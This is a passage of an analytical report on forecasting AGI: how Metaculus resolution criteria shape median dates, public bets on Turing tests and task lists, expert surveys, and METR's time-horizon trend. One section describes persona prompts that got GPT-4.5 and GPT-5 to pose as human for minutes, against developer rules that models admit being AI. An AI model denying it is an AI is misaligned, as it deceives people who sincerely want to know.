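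An Oxford-led experiment suggests that a chatbot's diagnostic accuracy depends heavily on the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. When the models received the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details, and the models often failed to ask for them. The experiment used 2024 models, and MAI-DxO might well do better, but its test can't show that because it used a well-informed gatekeeper instead of patients.

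### Klarna's customer service

The Swedish payments company Klarna provides one of the best-documented cases of a chatbot taking over conversations from staff. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which was two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11, and were about as satisfied as with people. Klarna came to use fewer agents, most of whom worked for outside contractors.

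In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the chatbot, and by late 2025 it estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents.

A chatbot built on 2024 technology took over two-thirds of the chats, which few would have predicted five years earlier. But those chats probably accounted for much less than two-thirds of the difficulty, because a question about a refund date takes a minute and a disputed payment can take a week. If the awkward cases went to people, the comparison of two minutes with 11 also overstates the chatbot's advantage. Klarna's experience is therefore evidence against the claim that such a chatbot could do the whole job, but it doesn't show how much of the job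 a model from late 2026 could do. Some customers would also want a person even if the chatbot's answers were just as good, so hiring people for their sake doesn't show that the chatbot lacks an ability.

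## How the wording of a forecast decides its date

People can argue about Klarna's chatbot or Microsoft's diagnostic system indefinitely because nobody agreed beforehand what would settle the matter. A forecasting site has to avoid this because it scores people on their predictions, so every question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how the question counts as answered. Forecasters who want a good score predict when those conditions will be met, even if the question's title suggests something different. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for "general" AI, and most of that three-year gap comes from differences in the resolution criteria.

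### What a median date means

For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads 100% probability over the possible dates, perhaps putting 10% on this year, 25% on next year and so on, with a little left for the next century. Metaculus averages these distributions, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the median and quartiles of the result.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of 7 February 2027 on 30 June 2025. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 20 November 2025 and a quarter after 4 December 2029, including 1.7% after 2200. The later half was much more spread out than the earlier half, which is normal because an invention can be late by any amount but can't arrive much earlier than today. A headline that gives only "February 2027" leaves out that forecasters thought a date in the 2030s quite possible.

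### Four tests for one system

The site lists the author of the weakly general question only as "Anthony". Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed it in January 2020, and about 1,800 people have answered. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text, which sets four tests:

- A Turing test. The system must reliably pass one hard enough to win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which was for fooling the judges by text alone.
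- Winograd schemas. These are puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the system has to work out what "it" is. The pass mark is 90%.
- SAT mathematics. The system must reach the 75th percentile of students, which meant a score of 600 in 2016, from images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Montezuma's Revenge. The system must learn this 1984 Atari game from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

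The author thought that a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this, although by definition three in four students score below the required SAT mark.

One unified system has to meet all four criteria, so several specialised programs behind a single screen would not count. The system should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when developers say credibly and confidently that their existing system could do all this. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

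On 14 February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the game. Those are three separate models, but a strong model from 2026 would presumably beat GPT-3 at interpreting pronouns and GPT-4 at mathematics.

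Mollick's count is generous under the question's exact wording. In OpenAI's own papers, GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd puzzles and 78% on WinoGrande, the harder set used as an example in the question. GPT-4 scored only 87.5% on WinoGrande. GPT-4.5 succeeded mostly in five-minute games, while Loebner conversations lasted up to 25 minutes in some years. The question doesn't specify which year's format applies.

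The SAT rule is stranger, because a chatbot could answer every problem correctly and still fail. Its training text almost certainly contains far more SAT exams than the limit of ten. That limit was a sensible guard against memorisation in 2020, but it could now disqualify every strong chatbot. A panel of three reasonable people would probably disregard it, though.

### The game nobody needs to play

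In Montezuma's Revenge, the player may have to make a long run of correct moves, such as climbing ladders, jumping over skulls and fetching keys, before scoring a point. A program that learns by trying random moves and repeating those that earn points therefore rarely makes progress. In 2018 OpenAI built a system that also earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar screens. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* reported that the system's best version found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them. But the system couldn't hold a conversation or sit an exam, and its training took about two billion frames of play, or roughly 9,000 hours at normal speed, compared with the 100 hours the question allows.

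By 2025 some people thought only the game kept the question open. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* called the question resolved "in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and of Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader was betting against it because of the game and the "unified" rule. That may have been a mistake, because the market's rule differed from Metaculus's and depended partly on whether "industry experts" agreed. Another trader refused to bet on those terms, calling industry experts biased.

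Nobody seems to have published a run of *Montezuma's Revenge* by GPT-6 Astra, but its record at other games suggests it would have a fair chance. Besides doing well at ARC-AGI-3, it finished *Portal*, a puzzle game from 2007, in 24 hours at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. It did less well in a 141-hour test on the open-ended game *Minecraft*. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that it got further than any other AI before a monster called a Creeper blew it up, and that it then farmed potatoes for several hours.

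*Montezuma's Revenge* is a much smaller world than *Minecraft*. The wording also makes the test easier for a slow model, because the limit is the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play, and experimenters could presumably pause the game while the model thinks.

### From 2042 to 2027

| Date of the reading | Median for weakly general AI | Time left to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2042 | About 20 years |
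| Early 2023 | January 2026 | About 3 years |
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | 19 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Just under 2 years |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2 years |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

The 16-year drop in the first year probably reflects real news about AI, since ChatGPT came out that year. Between early 2023 and June 2026, however, the median moved almost two and a half years later, even though chatbots improved at nearly everything. The most likely explanation is that forecasters had shifted from considering whether a system could pass to considering when anyone would bother to show it, since no company makes money by training a chatbot on a 42-year-old video game.

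The median date then moved nearly ten months earlier between the June and October readings. Astra came out between those readings, and its most striking new ability was learning unfamiliar games. That makes it the obvious cause, though the published figures can't confirm this.

The lower quartile of the October distribution was 23 September 2026, more than a month before the date of the reading, so forecasters were giving a better than one-in-four chance that weakly general AI already existed. Some of that probability may come from people who never updated an old forecast. But the rules allow a past date, because the question resolves to the date when someone first described the successful system in public, however long the panel takes to accept it. If the panel decided in 2028 that Astra qualified, the official date of weakly general AI would be September 2026.

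Metaculus's question can therefore stay open even as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomes people to the AGI era. Bauschard describes Brockman's remark as a historical claim, one that people confirm or drop in retrospect, and distinguishes it from a claim that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and Astra had passed. Closing the question requires a demonstration of the four abilities or a statement about them from the developer, and OpenAI seems to have offered neither. If Astra can do all four, a confident announcement from OpenAI that it can might be enough.

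Questions about what companies say are much easier to settle, because anyone can check press releases. But the answer depends as much on how willing a company is to make a bold claim as on its model. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. In October 2025 its forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI company would claim AGI that year.

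### The stricter question

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a stricter standard in August 2020, requiring tasks that at least some humans can do rather than tasks that are easy for a typical graduate. Manifold's question of the same name, which copies the criteria, lists the first as a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. In an adversarial test, the judges are told to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine, whereas most of the judges who met GPT-4.5 made small talk.

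The other criteria have little to do with conversation. One is a test of academic and professional knowledge that Dan Hendrycks helped to create, where passing requires an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. Another is a set of programming problems like those used in job interviews. The last requires a system with suitable robot hands to assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car.

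Aryo Gema and colleagues checked the knowledge test in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Because the answer key is so often wrong, even a system that knew virology perfectly could fall short of 75% in that subject.

In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was 4 April 2030. It had slipped to 2033 by October 2025 and was still 2033 in June 2026. It then fell to 8 November 2030 in October 2026 and to 15 April 2030 in early December, 11 days later than the forecast from nearly two years before. The date is a poor guide to chatbots in any case, because a system that talked like a person and knew everything would not qualify until it could also handle physical objects.

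Manifold's copy of the question showed 2036 in April 2026, and Metaculus's median in June 2026 was about three years earlier. Forecasters on the two sites may disagree less than this gap suggests, because Manifold displays the expected year, which is an average. A small chance of a very late date makes an average later but barely moves a median.

Combining forecasts is even riskier. The October listing also had a median of 28.1 months between the arrival of weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI". Forecasters don't expect superintelligence to arrive before general intelligence. The dates appear in that order because the figures come from different groups using different criteria, and because medians don't add up the way averages do.

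Some people consider even the strict question too easy. A very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the probability that it is at 76%. The market's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system that meets Metaculus' criteria AGI. This avoids the problems with answer keys and Ferraris, but traders must also predict the creator's judgment.

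### Twenty-four hours of interviews

The rules of Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor provide for a final test in 2029, so the bet doesn't depend on anyone taking an interest. Kurzweil (2002) explains in *A wager on the Turing test* that a committee of three will run the test, with one member for each side and a neutral third. The committee chooses three judges, and three people the judges don't know to compete with the computer. Each judge chats with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours in total. The human candidates may not have any help from machine intelligence, a rule that now looks essential, though it must have seemed fussy in 2002.

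To pass, the computer must fool two judges and match two of the people on median rank for humanness. The ranking condition is harder to meet. Suppose the imitation is perfect, so that the judges rank the candidates at random, and each judge labels only the last-placed candidate a machine. The computer would then meet the ranking condition 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. Whenever it did, it would also have fooled two judges, so a perfect imitation would fail the test nearly half the time.

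But a full session has at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. The perfect imitation succeeds 92% of the time if it has to pass only one of three, and 18% of the time if it has to pass all three. The committee can settle this when it writes the detailed procedure, but anyone forecasting the bet before then has to guess the number.

Even the deadline depends on the wording. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) quotes Kapor's prediction that no computer will have passed "by 2029", which many people would take to mean before 2029 begins. The rules of his bet with Kurzweil give Kurzweil until the end of that year.

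In the latest available odds, from 30 October 2025, 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). That month, forecasts on a very similar question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), implied only a little over 50% by the end of 2029. Their median was 10 May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033. "Informed" judges may be harder to fool, and nobody has promised to hold that test. Either could explain the gap of some 30 points. By June 2026, Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, had reported that two models had already passed, in the much shorter games that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran.

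### Who will supply the impostor?

The 85% depends partly on whether someone will supply a chatbot that pretends to be human, not only on what chatbots will be able to do. Under the rules, whoever calls for a session selects or provides the computer, which must keep claiming to be human for hours while the judges try to make it admit otherwise. Developers generally train their chatbots to acknowledge being AIs. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, for example, prohibit it from denying that it is an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know. A company might also not want to be known for building the most convincing fake human, since fraudsters would want to use it.

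This obstacle looks real but possible to overcome. The judges in the bet have agreed that someone may deceive them, so the computer would be acting more than lying. A persona prompt was enough to get GPT-4.5 to pose as a human for five minutes and GPT-5 for fifteen, though two hours of hostile questioning would be a much harder test. Kurzweil could also use an open model such as LLaMa, which anyone can retrain, but he would then be limited to the best open model of 2029.

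A forecaster who is 95% sure that the ability will exist, and 90% sure that somebody will supply a model that will use it if it does, should give the bet about 85%. Someone who is 85% sure of the ability and has no doubts about the supply should give the same number, so readers can't tell from the published odds which view a forecaster holds.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, avoid the problem of the unwilling impostor, because none of their tasks involves posing as a person. They agreed on ten in December 2024. Four are meant for ordinary adults:

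- following a new film, including its plot twists and when to laugh
- reading a new novel and answering questions that go beyond the literal text
- writing newspaper-quality obituaries with no invented facts
- learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two more need an expert: writing legal briefs with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check.

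Gary Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Miles Brundage chooses if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Even if AI manages the first six tasks and the proofs, Brundage still needs one of the three prize-level tasks, so the bet may depend on how "calibre", the vaguest word in the list, is interpreted. When they published the bet, a reader commented that those three tasks were verging on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, while forecasters on the same site gave 99% to AI reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it before 2030, and 90% to the proofs.

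As of December 2026 the bet is still open, and there seems to be no ruling on any of the tasks. Marcus has said he knew of no AI that had done any of them, but that doesn't decide the bet, because the judges are not supposed to fail AI on a task merely because nobody has tried it. The judges, whom the two men will choose together, have to decide whether AI could do each task at modest cost, for instance with a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

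On that reading, models can probably do the proof task already, since they wrote enormous machine-checked proofs in 2026. A later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The video-game task is less clear, because ARC-AGI-3 and *Portal* count in Astra's favour but the potatoes count against it.

### Ng's test of remote work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, proposes a test for what most people think AGI means. The test gives either a computer or a skilled professional a machine with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge then designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls while receiving feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

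Ng wants an unannounced test mainly because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any benchmark whose questions are fixed in advance. He also wants to reduce hype. He thinks companies promise AGI within months by quietly lowering the bar for what counts, and that students then avoid whole fields of study because they expect machines to take them over. He would consider it a good result if every system failed, because that would bring expectations down.

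Ng's test is the only one of these designed for the remote-worker bar, and its training period is relevant to Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job. But Ng doesn't specify a deadline or the number of judges or jobs, and a computer that passed as a call-centre operator might fail as a bookkeeper. Nobody seems to have run the test, and it would need much more precise wording before anyone could forecast it.

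### GPT-6 Astra under each rule

Newer models have overtaken Astra, but Astra is the one people called AGI, and its performance at games is unusually well documented. No panel has ruled on whether Astra passes any of these tests, so the verdicts below are estimates as of December 2026.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's "AGI era" | His own judgement | He thinks it is there | Met |
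| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, one unified system | Very probably good enough at SAT mathematics and Winograd schemas; no published Turing test or run of Montezuma's Revenge | Open, possibly met already |
| Metaculus, general AI | Two-hour adversarial Turing test, exams, programming, a model car | Nothing published on the Turing test or the car | Not met |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | Three judges, two hours with each candidate, two pass marks | No session held | Untested |
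| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks feasible by the end of 2027 | Strong on proofs, mixed on games, no prize-level books or screenplays known | Probably not met |
| Ng | Days of unannounced remote work, done as well as a skilled person | 41.4% on AutomationBench's long chains of actions | Untested, and likely to depend on the job |

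## What expert surveys and trend lines predict, and how accurate they have been

Forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by surveying many researchers, repeatedly questioning the same panel, or extrapolating from past progress. The largest survey of researchers gives 2047 for machines that beat people at every task. A selected panel gives 2050, with an important condition, for machines that beat strong professionals at desk work. The best-known trend line reaches month-long software tasks in September 2027. These forecasts are of different events, and none is about conversation. The first two events meet or exceed the remote-worker bar, and the third covers only part of it.

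### Asking thousands of researchers

In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues answered a survey run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The results appeared in a journal two years later, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, so the data look newer than they are. The respondents knew ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they answered before the reasoning models of 2024 and later existed.

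Unlike the AAAI in its question about scaling, Grace and colleagues asked when two milestones would be reached, one for tasks and the other for occupations. Both required machines to be able to do the work without help, better and more cheaply than people, and respondents were told to consider only feasibility, not adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

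| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The occupation date should be no later than the task date. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Yet the occupation date is 69 years later, and the gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two questions, so a difference of opinion between the groups is not a plausible explanation.

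Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know" the explanation. They point out that only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job probably leads people to give later dates than thinking about "tasks" in general. This is a guess, but it fits the pattern in the table. The 10% dates are only ten years apart, so the groups differed much less about how soon full automation might come than about how long the last jobs might take to automate.

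The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied a year for each. The other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied a probability for each. On the task question, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who supplied years and 34 years away (2057) for people who supplied probabilities. The published 2047 is a blend of the two. Perhaps being asked about 50 years ahead made a long wait seem more reasonable.

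The predicted year, 2047, deserves little weight, but the change between surveys deserves more. The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The question's wording was nearly the same each time, so it can't account for the jump.

Even if the 2047 forecast is correct, we can learn little from it about chatbots, because it covers "every task", including wiring a house. Survey respondents expected that to be among the last milestones machines would reach, and a program could match people in conversation decades before any machine could wire a house.

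### Following the same people

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, is known for studying superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. More than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer a new set of questions roughly every month. LEAP uses the term "expert" broadly. According to its *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts in that round included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 57 people from industry and 97 from policy think tanks.

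A panel has two advantages over a single large survey. Researchers can ask the same people the same question again to see whether they have changed their minds, and can check within months who was right on some questions.

The panel's AGI dates come from its eighth wave, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To qualify, a system has to be on sale and to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. That is the remote-worker bar, with a very good worker in every field as the standard. (A footnote to the same post describes the bar as "top human performance", which is harder still.)

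The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The predicted dates assume that AGI will be built at all. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is midway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' even-odds date is in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, since the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date.

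It isn't clear whether these dates have moved since 2025, because the institute published a comparison for a different question, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most participants hardly changed their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the next wave, which asked instead about catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline. The AGI dates from the spring therefore seem to be the panel's latest, and they predate both GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

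The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. In the panel's white paper, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. They add that the vast majority of forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

### What "23%" meant

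For the panel's first report, in November 2025, panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' figure for rapid progress was 23%. The institute misreported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and the mistake spread widely. Aigazine, a news site, wrote that experts were putting "23% odds" on it.

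The two statements are very different, because a prediction that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is compatible with any probability from zero to 46% that a majority will. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but also certain that 23% of the panel will be enthusiasts who call it rapid, would answer 23% and see no chance of a majority. Another expert would also answer 23% if they saw a 46% chance that just over half of the panel will choose "rapid" and otherwise expected nobody to choose it.

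Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, had also objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left no option for panelists who expected less. That complaint seems fair, because "slow" then lumps together people who expect AI to be very impressive by 2030 and people who expect it to stall. The blogger titotal explained the error about percentages in full, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and its announcement. The revision corrected the description of the answers, but it could not provide the experts' probability of rapid progress, because nobody had asked them for it.

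### Extending a measured line

METR's time horizon depends less on opinion. The organisation pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. Then it gives AI models the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people needed. One way to write the curve is

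success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage. It isn't the time that the model spends, which is usually much shorter.

A 50% success rate is not much use to an employer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, so requiring the higher rate cut the length of the tasks it could complete by a factor of more than five.

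Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and estimated that the best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The published version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues reported that by 20 November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

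METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is about 6.2 times a horizon of 27 hours. Growing that much takes log₂(6.2), or 2.63, doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about nine and a half months, which gives early September 2027. The older, slower trend had given 2030.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human testers were systematically too fast or too slow by as much as individual testers typically differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. To show how much the answer depends on these inputs, the table applies that factor in both directions and also uses the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) calculated in January for the whole period since 2019.

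| Horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 3.6 months | Early September 2027 |
| 27 hours | 196 days | April 2028 |
| 12 hours | 3.6 months | January 2028 |
| 62 hours | 3.6 months | April 2027 |

All four dates fall within about a year of each other, so errors of this kind hardly matter to someone choosing between 2027 and 2050. The bigger assumption is that the line stays straight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to check whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It doesn't between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the relation is close to regular, which is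 mildly reassuring for the extrapolation, but nobody knows whether it stays regular up to 167 hours. The human times for long tasks are also the least certain, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

Month-long tasks may not be a meaningful category. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, points out that several people can't share a one-hour debugging job, whereas teams routinely split up projects that last months. Cotra suggests that many long projects may really be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that reliably manage two weeks of work could manage far longer projects by dividing them up, and progress would look like a sudden jump. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because somebody still has to understand the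 whole project well enough to divide it.

Other forecasters assume the trend will accelerate. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, assumes that each doubling may come more easily than the last and that AI will speed up AI research. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had pushed his dates back in January 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the dates forward again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

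The new date depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR (2026) had already warned, when listing its method's limitations, that this kind of model is very sensitive to how quickly the doublings speed up. Changing that setting alone moves the arrival of automated programmers from 2028 to 2050.

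### What a month-long horizon leaves out

The most obvious omission from METR's tasks is conversation. In January, METR listed as a limitation that none of its tasks involved several rounds of exchange with a human. The tasks it has added since are longer or more open-ended, but not necessarily conversational. A model with a horizon of 167 hours could still keep using a figure that the user withdrew two messages earlier, as models did in the experiments on split-up instructions. Those tasks were very short by METR's measure. The snowball problem, for instance, takes a person only a few minutes. So the September 2027 forecast does not apply to the first two bars, passing for human and matching a typical adult.

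METR's trend is only a partial forecast for the remote-worker bar. Its tasks are self-contained, and its human testers start without the context that would make a regular employee quicker. Horizons also vary by field. In 2025 METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, which it may not, a 27-hour programming horizon would correspond to about 16 to 40 minutes of ordinary computer use.

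METR tried to fill part of this gap in November by adding tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, similarly found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that it may not extend to other work.

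Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI with estimates based on METR's trend. Faisal reports that Naam put the real-world horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The trend-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

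Those multiples are probably too high. Naam derived the horizons he used for comparison from a separate index of benchmark scores, not from METR measurements. Employees may also hand over some tasks that nobody could complete, which would lower the 80% figure more than the 50% one. Naam lists this objection himself. But OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. If that ratio stayed the same, a horizon of a working month on METR's tasks in September 2027 might correspond to two or three days of an actual researcher's work. Naam argues that the gap is growing.

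### How the forecasts have turned out

None of the AGI forecasts has resolved, but many narrower ones have, and experts have mostly underestimated progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

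LEAP's panelists also underestimated progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had 15 problems, according to a reader's comment. The experts had in effect predicted that a model would solve two of them in 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

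In spring 2026, the panel predicted METR's 80% horizon for the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by December, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

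The panel's forecast about famous mathematics is harder to score. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved about fourteen months later. The usual scoring rule squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. The median forecast scores 0.4², or 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The experts were right that a solution was more likely than not, but someone who gives 60% for a fifteen-year period can't have put much of that probability on the first year and a half.

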